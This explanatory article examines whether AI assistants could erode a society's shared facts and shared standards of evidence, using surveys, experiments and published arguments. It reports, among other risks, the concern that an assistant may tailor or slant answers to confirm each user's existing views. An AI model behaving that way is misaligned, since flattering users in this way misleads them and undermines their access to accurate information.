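# Could AI assistants fracture society's shared reality?

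## What a shared reality is and how it can fail

An AI assistant is a computer system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. Many people now use one to settle factual questions they would once have taken to a newspaper, a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. The assistant answers in fluent prose, in a conversation nobody else sees, and sometimes gives two people different answers to the same question. Some researchers fear that this could in time leave a society without agreed facts or agreed ways of settling them, and that such a society would hold together less well.

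*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, includes "loss of consensus reality" among the risks. It describes this risk as highly personalised, AI-generated misinformation that shows people only what fits their existing beliefs, undermines shared reality and weakens social cohesion. That description combines falsehood, personalisation, disagreement and weakened social ties. These need to be distinguished, because each can occur without the others and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

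### How an AI assistant works

Every assistant is built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The program predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. After many repetitions, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it on human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question and mark the one they like best, and the training makes similar answers more frequent. The answers people like are usually true, but this method doesn't guarantee it. Some training also rewards answers that pass a computer's check, such as code that works.

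Language models can repeat errors from published text in their answers. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. Language models later cited it as a real disorder to people seeking medical information.

One model can also answer two people differently for reasons outside its training. One reason is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company offering the assistant places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It may, for example, set the tone or rule out certain subjects. Another is memory, which consists of notes or past conversations that the software adds to later ones. Someone who once mentioned a diabetic child may therefore get a different answer about breakfast cereal from a neighbour who never did.

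### Two layers of agreement

A shared reality is broad agreement in a population on basic facts and on which sources and methods settle factual disputes. Basic facts are those that public decisions rest on and that evidence could in principle settle, such as who won an election or how many people a disease has killed. Broad agreement is far less than unanimity, which no large population has ever had.

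Of the two parts of the definition, agreement on sources and methods is the one that lets people resolve disagreements about facts. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether burglaries in their town went up last year. If both trust the police figures, they can settle the question by looking them up. If one thinks the police manipulate the figures, looking them up won't settle it, and the neighbours will argue about whom to believe instead. A population that no longer agrees on sources and methods may keep agreeing about old facts out of habit, then split over the next new one.

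RAND's *About Truth Decay*, an overview of the American research organisation's work on the declining role of facts in public life, lists growing disagreement about facts and falling trust in formerly respected sources as separate trends. Pollak and colleagues focus mostly on sources. They describe an "epistemic destabilisation" in which people no longer agree on which sources are authoritative, what counts as evidence or who counts as a reliable witness.

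People can agree on facts and still disagree on values. Two voters can agree on exactly what a benefit costs but differ over whether the state should pay it. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* treats disagreement over policy as potentially healthy for a democracy, because it exposes people to other perspectives, as long as it comes without hatred. Dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political camp is called affective polarisation, and the same paper says it is only moderately related to disagreement over issues. *The evolving study of political polarization* explains that researchers measure it with "feeling thermometers", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party, and with questions such as how they would feel about a marriage across party lines. A country could score badly on these measures even if its citizens agreed on the facts.

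Scales like these vary from study to study, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a group's answers are. On a thermometer that runs from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average answer by 5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group past about 8% of the others. If the standard deviation were only 10 points, the same 5-point shift would be an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Because standard deviations express a change relative to how much people already differ, they are useful for comparing studies but a poor guide to whether a change matters.

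### Why it matters that others know

In Hans Christian Andersen's tale, all the onlookers can see that the emperor is naked, but they keep admiring his clothes until a child says aloud that he has none. The onlookers learn nothing new about the emperor, but they now know that the others have noticed too, and they stop deferring to him and start ridiculing him. Pinker uses the story in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge* to distinguish private knowledge, which many people may hold at once, from common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

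The endless chain matters in practice when people have to act together. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the standard example of two army divisions that will win if they attack at the same moment and lose if either attacks alone. If one general sends the other a message, he cannot be sure that it arrived. If the second general replies, he cannot be sure that his reply arrived. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no finite number of messages removes it. Milder versions are common in everyday life. For example, drivers keep to the right because they know the rule and know that oncoming drivers know it too.

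People rely on public events instead of thinking through an infinite chain. If something happens openly in front of everyone, they assume that everyone knows it and knows that the others do. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with short stories. In one version, two neighbours watched a car crash together; in another, one of them learned of it from a roommate, without the other's knowledge. When the characters had witnessed the event together, readers were on average 88% certain that they knew of it and 73% certain of beliefs nested six deep ("she knows that he knows that she knows..."). Readers were much less certain of such nested beliefs when the knowledge was one-sided. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, people were more likely to risk a joint venture after a public signal than after a chain of one-way messages.

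Elections depend on a shared reality. A count settles an election when the losers accept it and expect others to accept it too. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, say an electoral commission can create that expectation from the top down by announcing the winner. Shared expectations can also form from below through many conversations. In the paper's simulations, such expectations sometimes spread to the whole population, sometimes break into clusters and sometimes disappear. De Freitas and colleagues describe the opposite of a public announcement, in which residents of an apartment building each see an act of vandalism through a crack in the drapes and cannot tell whether anyone else was looking. A private answer from an assistant is similar because the user cannot tell who else received it, even if a million people got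 the same answer that evening.

### Agreement without accuracy

A population can agree and be wrong, and its agreement can increase without its accuracy improving. Suppose two people ask the same yes-or-no questions, each using a different source that is right 90% of the time. If the sources err independently, both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the two people agree on 82% of questions. If they both use one of these sources instead, and it gives them identical answers, they agree on every question but are both wrong on 10%.

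Sharing one source leaves both people as accurate as before, but they never disagree, so they have nothing to alert them to a mistake. With independent sources, they disagree on 18% of questions, and each time they can tell that somebody has made a mistake and that it would be worth checking.

Different assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 describes errors in probability estimates, so applying it to the yes-or-no example only illustrates the rough scale.

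| Where the two people get their answers | Both right | Both wrong | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, independent errors | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Two sources, errors correlated at 0.77 | 88% | 8% | 96% |
| One source, identical answers | 90% | 10% | 100% |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where one plausible wrong option can mislead every model, and answers in open conversation may vary more.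 Still, a second assistant is a much weaker check on the first than an independent witness would be.

### Three kinds of failure

Factual divergence, in which groups or individuals come to believe different things about matters of fact, is the failure most people have in mind. Pollak and colleagues sketch possible futures that include an archipelago of subcultures, each with its own standards of evidence, and a more extreme outcome they call atomisation, in which every person paired with an AI system forms a separate island. They do not claim to have measured either.

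General doubt is a state in which people stop trusting any source or evidence, true or false. The political theorist Hannah Arendt said in an interview in The New York Review of Books that when everybody always lies to you, "nobody believes anything any longer". A survey might miss this failure, because people who believe nothing do not split into camps with rival facts.

People can have a shared reality and still be wrong about something. For decades biologists agreed that human cells have 48 chromosomes. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, Theophilus Painter settled on that number in the early 1920s, even though he noted that his best cells showed only 46. At least 40 studies confirmed 48 over the next 33 years, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed in 1956 that the right number was 46. Biologists were able to correct the mistake because they still agreed that a careful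 count of chromosomes would settle the question.

The distinction also matters for choosing remedies. A source that everybody consults would reduce factual divergence but make shared error more likely, and it would not help people who doubt sources in general, because they would not believe it.

### When both camps accept the same video

On 7 January 2026, a U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and bystanders filmed it. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026) reported that the Trump administration saw defensive shots in the footage, while some Democrats saw a reckless use of power. Experts told the site that people often see the same video differently. *They Saw a Protest*, an article in the *Stanford Law Review*, uses the term "cultural cognition" for the unconscious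 influence of group commitments on what people perceive.

The two camps had access to the same evidence, so it is debatable whether they lacked a shared reality. In a YouGov (2026) poll taken about ten days after the shooting, 73% of Americans said they had seen video of it. Among Republicans, 67% said that Good's car had hit an agent and 53% said that she had been trying to run an agent over. The figures among Democrats were 13% and 3%. The parties split just as sharply on whether the shooting was justified. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in FOX 5 DC's *Majority of voters think Minneapolis shooting was not justified, new poll shows*, Republicans called it justified by 77% to 10%, while Democrats called it unjustified by 92% to 4%.

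These questions are of different kinds. Whether the car touched the agent is a basic fact, and the camps had come to disagree about it. Whether the shooting was justified depends partly on values, such as how much danger an officer should have to face before firing. Good's intention falls between the two, because it is a matter of fact that no camera can record directly.

Agreement on what counts as evidence had held up better. YouGov asked a random half of its respondents to watch two short videos before answering, and 90% agreed. Among Republicans who watched, 24% said that Good had not threatened the agents, compared with 9% of Republicans who were not asked to watch. Democrats moved the other way, with 47% of those who watched saying she had not followed orders, compared with 27% of those who were not asked. The comparison leaves out people who declined to watch, so it probably overstates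 the effect somewhat, and most of the gap between the parties remained. But the footage drew both sides closer, which would have been unlikely if either had rejected it as evidence.

Some of the remaining gap may not reflect sincere belief. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, points out in Persuasion's *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* that factual disagreement between parties shrinks when surveys pay for correct answers, allow "don't know" and screen out inattentive respondents. Williams thinks the deeper division is "interpretive polarization", in which people fit agreed facts into rival stories. His example is the case of Henry Nowak, a British student whom police handcuffed as he lay dying of stab wounds, after his killer's family had accused him of a racist assault. Body cameras recorded it, and few people dispute what happened, but the populist right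 took it as proof that the justice system is biased against white people, while most liberals saw an isolated tragedy.

By the two-layer definition, Britons who argue over Nowak's death still share a reality, at least about that night. The definition is deliberately narrow and leaves out some differences in how people see their country. An assistant could tell two people only true things and still leave them with very different pictures of it by choosing which facts to mention. The definition does cover part of that difference, because "isolated tragedy" and "biased system" are partly claims about how often such things happen and to whom, which someone could check by counting.

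## The argument that AI assistants could fracture shared reality

Writers who fear for shared reality usually state only part of their argument. Set out in full, it has six premises.

| Premise | What it says | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Many people settle factual questions by asking assistants. | People use assistants mainly for other tasks, such as drafting and coding, and take disputed facts elsewhere. |
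| Misplaced trust | People trust fluent answers more than the answers deserve. | People doubt and check answers on the subjects where assistants often go wrong. |
| Difference | The answers differ between people, or confirm what each person already believes. | People who ask about the same fact get the same answer, whatever their politics or their history with the assistant. |
| Uptake | People's beliefs follow the answers. | Beliefs, and people's confidence in them, end up where they would have been without the answers. |
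| Weak correction | The public sources that would correct the differences weaken. | News, official statistics and reference works still reach and persuade people on all sides. |
| Damage | Losing agreed facts harms cooperation and cohesion. | People who disagree about facts cooperate as well, and like each other as much, as people who agree. |

AI assistants could fracture shared reality only if many people ask them about facts and the answers change what those people believe.

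The argument does not depend on misplaced trust. Someone who knows that an assistant is right 95% of the time, and trusts it exactly that much, will still believe most of its errors, because they look just like its correct answers. Misplaced trust makes this worse by discouraging people from checking.

The argument almost requires that assistants give different people different answers. If everyone got the same answers and believed them, their beliefs would converge, whether the answers were right or wrong. But identical answers can still divide people who respond to them differently. Suppose 40% of each of two political camps wrongly thinks that crime has risen, and an assistant correctly tells everyone that it has fallen. If half the mistaken people in one camp believe the assistant and none in the other do, 20% of the first camp will still be wrong, compared with 40% of the second.

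The premise about weak correction goes further than the argument needs, because public sources could stay as strong as ever and still fail to keep up with a growing number of conflicting answers. The premise about damage matters only for the conclusion about cohesion, so readers who only want to know whether agreed facts are disappearing can ignore it.

All six premises are matters of degree, and any of them can be true to too small an extent to matter. In an invented example, 60% of adults ask an assistant a disputed question, 20% of those get an unusual answer, a third of those believe it, and half of the believers never see a correction. Then 2% of all adults end up with an unusual belief that is never corrected (0.6 × 0.2 × 1/3 × 0.5). If 60% of askers got an unusual answer instead of 20%, that share would be 6%. Evidence of heavy use therefore establishes little without figures for the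 other steps.

### A second route, through doubt

Shared reality could fail even if people learn to distrust assistants and seldom believe their answers. If people also came to doubt official counts and genuine videos, no source would be trusted enough to settle the next dispute. This could happen even if assistants gave everyone the same answers. People would only need to encounter many convincing falsehoods, or hear that such falsehoods are everywhere, and have no easy way to identify reliable sources.

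AI assistants could fracture shared reality if they lead people to trust assistants too much or to trust everything too little. Both could happen at once, for example to someone who believes an assistant and nothing else. But if high trust and low trust both count as confirmation, no survey could contradict the argument. Evidence of calibrated trust, meaning that people believe reliable sources more than unreliable ones, would count against both possibilities.

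### How the argument developed

The earliest version of the argument concerns doubt, and it predates today's assistants. In 2016 Aviv Ovadya, an engineer who had worked at technology companies, warned colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area of an "Infocalypse", a crisis of misinformation on social platforms. Warzel (2018) reported in the BuzzFeed News article *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* that Ovadya called what might follow "reality apathy". Ovadya described an inbox in which every piece of spam looks exactly like a message from a friend. The owner cannot tell the real messages from the fakes and eventually ignores them all. Ovadya feared that citizens would give up on the news in the same way, as people already do in places where information is poor and they assume it is wrong.

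In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) asked which hurts civilisation more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". His main concern was forged audio and video. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) also considered machine-written text and pointed out that the mere possibility of forgery can do harm. People had already used allegations of faked video to justify a coup in Gabon and to exonerate a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

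Researchers on "epistemic security" added the link from shared belief to collective action. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), Seger, Avin and colleagues defined epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They held workshops on six imagined crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction. According to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary by CSER, the Cambridge research centre that led the project, people are less likely to act together if they share no belief about what a crisis is or whether a proposed response would work. The workshops also pointed to insular online communities that reject challenges to their views. Imagined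 crises are useful for finding a society's weak points, but they cannot show how likely those points are to fail.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applied these concerns to language models a year before ChatGPT appeared. It warned that misinformation from language technologies could "undermine society's shared epistemology", and that a false answer could make people more confident in an unfounded opinion they already held. It also described an opposite risk, that a model may further marginalize minority views by presenting the majority's opinion as fact.

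By 2024 the argument was explicitly about assistants. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Marchal, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) reasoned that people readily believe friends and family and may come to trust a personal assistant similarly. An assistant that learns from its user's reactions may then give partial or slanted answers to match the user's views. They call the result for society "epistemic fragmentation", in which people hold conflicting understandings of reality and do not engage with each other's beliefs. They also describe a loop that would weaken public sources, in which low-quality machine-written text fills the web, people find it harder to find reliable information there, and they depend more on their assistants.

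Marchal and colleagues noted that researchers had not settled whether online misinformation shapes political beliefs, and that recent studies had found that recommendation algorithms strongly influence what people see but have no measurable effect on their political beliefs. If assistants resemble those algorithms, the argument could fail because tailored answers might not change what people believe. The chapter also warned that dependence on assistants might homogenise the ideas people meet online. An assistant could not make people's answers to the same question both more alike and more different, but it could give uniform answers about chemistry and tailored ones about politics.

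### Recent versions

A guest essay in VentureBeat argues that personalisation could fracture shared reality. As assistants adapt their tone, answers and even conclusions to each user, "each person becomes increasingly their own island". People would then struggle to agree on the facts, rather than disagreeing mainly about values. But the essay treats this divergence as a forecast, conceding that two users who ask the same question today may get similar answers and that companies have not fully realised such tailoring on public platforms.

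Seger (2023) makes a more cautious case in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), arguing that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising with the crises it faces. A population that agreed well enough to handle a slow-moving problem might not agree quickly enough to handle a fast one, even if its grasp of facts has not weakened. Demos, a British think tank, is gloomier. In a project with the Alan Turing Institute, it describes epistemic security as "becoming ever more difficult to defend", and blames realistic fakes and falling trust in government and traditional news.

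### Cheap claims and costly checks

Some pessimists argue that AI makes claims easier to produce but not to check. A language model can write a plausible paragraph with almost no effort, but finding out whether the paragraph is true may still take an expert an afternoon or a court a year. If a newsroom can check 20 claims a day, it leaves 80% unchecked when 100 arrive and 98% when 1,000 arrive. On this argument, society runs out of claims that everybody knows someone has checked, even though true claims remain.

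The same reasoning applies to a single user. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making only when

*p* × *L* > *c*

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* claims that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time. People ignore or check the less accurate model, but they come to rely on the more accurate one and believe its occasional errors. This is partly because checking is worthwhile less often when errors are rare. If an assistant is wrong half the time, checking an answer is worth the effort when the loss from an error would be more than twice that effort, but the loss has to be more than 100 times the effort if the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time.

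However, people can become better informed even if they almost stop checking what they are told, provided the assistant is more accurate than the sources they would otherwise use. Over 1,000 questions, someone who never checks an assistant that is right 99% of the time picks up 10 false beliefs, compared with 50 from relying on a source that is right 95% of the time.

Political facts are a harder case because *L* includes only the user's own loss. A voter who is wrong about inflation loses next to nothing, since one vote almost never decides an election, although a million such mistakes might. Few voters therefore have a selfish reason to check even an unreliable source. It is easier to rely on a confident tone, a familiar name or what others seem to believe. In the extreme case, people would coordinate by guessing what everyone else will accept, with little regard for whether it is true.

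The claim that all checking remains laborious is too strong, because AI reduces the work of checking too. A computer can verify a formal proof or test a program, and an assistant can compare a claim with dozens of documents in a minute. Marchal and colleagues expected fact-checkers to face vast amounts of machine-written material, but they also reported that several fact-checking organisations were building language models to automate part of the work. Readers can also save effort by judging a source on its record instead of checking every claim it makes.

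The claim holds up better for two kinds of checking. The first requires new evidence from the world. If nobody has written down whether a minister took a bribe, for example, more reading will not settle the question. The second has to convince opponents. Two people whose assistants give different verdicts are no closer to agreement than the neighbours who disputed the police figures. People take time to accept a checker, and faster software does not necessarily shorten that time.

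Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes how official reporting was slow after a 2024 attack in Southport, England. Before the riots that followed, fabricated stories about the perpetrator's identity fuelled incitement against Muslims and migrants. These stories spread on social media, so the case illustrates the danger of slow confirmation but does not show that AI assistants add to it.

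### Philosophical vertigo

The most ambitious recent version of this argument is the August 2026 paper by Pollak and colleagues. Pollak and Morrin work at the psychiatry institute of King's College London, and Shanahan is a computer scientist at Imperial College London. They focus more on the standards people use to decide what to believe than on any particular belief. They call a loosening of these standards "philosophical vertigo" and give it three components. The first is the breakdown of agreement on authoritative sources described earlier. The second is "ontological shock", in which people abruptly rethink what kinds of things exist, for instance whether a machine could have a mind. The third is "affective saturation", a pervasive feeling that everything is urgent and meaningful because enormous change is near.

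Pollak and colleagues propose two pathways to this condition. One, the public pathway, can affect people who never use an assistant. They imagine a household that sees advertisements for a new artificial companion, hears warnings about cloned voices and watches software finish weeks of work in seconds. These experiences make the family less sure what they can conclude from a voice on the telephone, or what counts as a person, even though their beliefs about any particular election or disease stay the same.

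The private pathway works through conversation. The paper treats an assistant's answer as testimony, which people weigh against what they already think, and suggests that warmth, memory and an appealing persona may increase the weight they give it. For example, suppose someone thinks a claim is 20% likely, and an assistant says it is true. If the person thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the claim should now seem 50% likely. If a warmer manner makes the assistant seem right 95% of the time, the same answer raises the figure to about 83%, although the evidence has not changed. Pollak and colleagues worry most about lasting changes of this sort in how people form beliefs, which they call "epistemic drift".

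Each pathway could strengthen the other. Someone who has heard serious people debate whether AI is conscious may more readily accept an assistant as an authority after a few remarkable conversations. Some users then publish the ideas they developed with an assistant. Other people adopt those ideas, and the resulting text may help train later models. The bogus eye condition mentioned earlier is the paper's example of how little text it can take for a made-up claim to reappear in a model's answers.

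The paper then outlines three possible futures. The worst is the atomisation described earlier, in which each person shares an isolated set of beliefs with an AI system or, later, a group of AI agents.

"Paracosm proliferation" is the paper's name for the less extreme archipelago of subcultures. A paracosm is an elaborate imaginary world with its own inhabitants, rules and history, like those the Brontë siblings invented as children. Sustaining one normally takes months or years of effort, partly because people have to imagine both sides of every conversation with its inhabitants. A language model can supply the inhabitants' side immediately. In this future, many groups form around such worlds and recruit members, but none grows large enough to change public institutions or support a common public life.

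In the hopeful case, called "cosmopoiesis" (roughly "world-making"), some of the new frameworks spread so widely that law, the economy and culture reorganise around them. People then either agree on new standards for things like evidence and agency, or at least share a way of mapping their disagreements. That would restore the part of shared reality that concerns sources and methods, though the new standards could be worse than the old ones. To make this outcome more likely, Pollak and colleagues recommend "philosophical corrigibility", the habit of being clear about what would change one's mind.

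The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Its most striking evidence is clinical reports of delusions that developed in conversation with chatbots, which it treats as the visible extreme of a milder and much more common effect. Rare, severe cases do not show that milder ones are common, though they may be. The paper also points to online communities that share a vocabulary of spirals and awakening, but says it is unclear how far these reflect life offline. It cites polling in which about 10% of adults said that AI is already conscious. This shows that people disagree about the nature of AI, which no agreed test can yet settle, but not whether they are losing agreement on election results or death rates.

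The authors disclose that Shanahan is an employee and shareholder of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that Pollak and Morrin have received OpenAI grants to investigate psychological harms associated with AI. Researchers could in principle test their idea of atomisation by asking heavy users of assistants what evidence would settle various factual disputes, and checking whether their answers grow more varied over time than those of similar people who rarely use assistants.

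## Misplaced trust in fluent answers and general doubt about evidence

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, found that 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, including 24% who use them every day. The most common purpose is searching for information, which 42% of all adults do with a chatbot, or about six in seven chatbot users. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who say they never use a chatbot still read answers that a language model wrote.

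AI use has grown quickly, according to Pew's surveys and the polls behind the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

| Share of US adults who... | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| use chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
| use ChatGPT | 18% (2023) | 44% (February 2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
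| use AI daily in their personal lives | 14% (April 2025) | 21% (November 2025) | NORC |
| never use AI in their personal lives | 51% (April 2025) | 38% (November 2025) | NORC |

Pew reworded its questions in 2026, and before then it asked them only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. These changes may explain some of the rise, but they can't explain all of it, because the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% between 2023 and 2025, while the wording stayed the same.

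Far fewer people go to assistants for news. In the February 2026 survey, 13% of adults said they did. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* describes an earlier Pew survey in which 2% said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, or 25% in total. The gap is probably due to the way the questions were asked, since every other kind of use grew between the surveys. People who can answer "rarely" probably count occasions that they forget when ticking a list of purposes. Fewer than 1% said they preferred chatbots to other sources of news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 countries and territories, found that 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, including 15% of those under 25.

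The pattern is similar for elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five respondents had looked up election information with AI. The questions differ too much to tell which figure is more accurate. But even at 21%, tens of millions of people had consulted an assistant about the midterms or planned to. The premise about use therefore holds easily for everyday information, but only for a minority when the facts are political.

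### What people say about trust, and what they do

Most Americans say they distrust AI. In a February YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, 58% trusted it not much or not at all, and about a third trusted it at least a fair amount. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI use had risen since the year before but trust remained low. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, and another 30% gave them as a minor one. Among people who do get news from chatbots, only 24% find it easy to tell what is true, and about half at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

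Yet the same public is fairly content with the answers it gets. Gottfried and colleagues found that 28% of adults think chatbots help how informed they are, while 5% think chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so these figures equal 57% and 10% of users. People can hold both attitudes because a question about trust in "AI" also brings to mind job losses, surveillance and weapons. Someone can distrust all of those and still believe what an assistant says about a boiler. General trust polls are therefore a poor test of the premise. Experiments can show more directly whether people believe a particular answer when they should not.

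### Why fluency misleads

Among people, fluency is usually a sign of knowledge. Someone who explains a tax rule in the right vocabulary, in a sensible order and without hesitating has probably studied or worked with tax law, because the vocabulary is hard to pick up any other way. Suppose that 80% of people who know the rule can explain it fluently, and that 20% of those who don't know it can sound just as fluent. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker knows the rule should raise that to 80% after hearing a fluent explanation.

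A language model writes fluently whether or not its claims are true. If it is equally fluent in both cases, its fluency is no evidence for a claim, and a reader who thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true should stay at 50%. A reader who judges the model's fluency as they would a person's will still move higher, say, to 80%.

Models sometimes express doubt when they are likely to be wrong, but training often discourages this. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), point out that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

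In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people an assistant's answers to test questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, participants became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

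An experiment on fact-checking shows how this confidence can mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness, Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Working alone, people were right about 59% of the time. With an explanation from ChatGPT, they were right 74% of the time, about as often as people who had read relevant passages from an encyclopedia, and they needed less time. But on the claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. This is the pattern one would expect if people mostly take ChatGPT's word.

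Small changes in wording reduce misplaced trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. In a later experiment with 308 people, Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

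The participants in these experiments had little at stake, and a reader with a sick child may check an answer more carefully than a paid volunteer would. The experiments also used older models, which made more mistakes than current ones, though nothing in the results suggests that people would be any better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

### The dispute over epistemia

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "epistemia" for a condition in which fluency replaces judgment, so that a plausible answer makes people feel they know something although nobody has done the work that would justify believing it. The paper divides human judgment into seven stages and compares each with a step in a language model's operation. For example, the model splits text into fragments where a person takes in a situation,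 uses numerical representations of words where a person draws on memory and concepts, and predicts the next word where a person weighs values.

They argue that epistemia would persist even if the answers were accurate, because it arises from how the models are built. This makes it different from the usual complaint about errors. Someone who asks an assistant for the boiling point of ethanol and gets the right number has a true belief, but may have no idea why it is true or what to say to a neighbour whose assistant gave another figure.

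Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning but reject the reasoning behind it in *Beyond Epistemia*, the most detailed reply so far. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who can draw on colleagues, instruments and institutions with a model stripped of everything around it, including its search tools and the people who read its output, so much of the gap between the two follows from how the comparison was set up. Individual people also misjudge situations, express too much confidence and rationalise. Human knowledge is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch those failings. Astronomers can rely on a telescope, though it does not perceive as they do, because they know how to check what it shows.

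The two sides disagree about what causes the problem, and therefore about what could fix it. If epistemia comes from the architecture of language models, better sources and warnings will only reduce it. If it comes from the way people use the text, as Cabitza and Colombo think, then answers whose origins a reader can trace and contest could help a great deal. Kim's finding about links to sources gives the second view some support. But Cabitza and Colombo's argument depends on the practices that surround an assistant's use, such as a hospital having a pharmacist check the dose. A person alone with a phone has none of these practices, and a large share of the questions in Pew's figures probably come from people in that position.

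### How often the answers are wrong

Trust in AI answers is misplaced only if it exceeds their accuracy, and measurements of accuracy depend heavily on the subject and on what the testers count as a fault. The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

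The 20% figure is closer to what matters for false beliefs than the headline 45%, because an answer can credit the wrong broadcaster and still get the event right. The broadcasters graded answers about their own journalism, and they have an interest in the outcome because assistants compete with them for readers. Even so, a major inaccuracy in one answer out of five is a lot for people who believe most of what they read. In a companion survey for the BBC, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of the news, and almost half of those under 35 did.

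Before the American midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of AI products on more practical questions. Its summary, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), covers seven products, including Google's search summaries, and 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for instance, missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Across all the questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

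On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The systems also refused, failed or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

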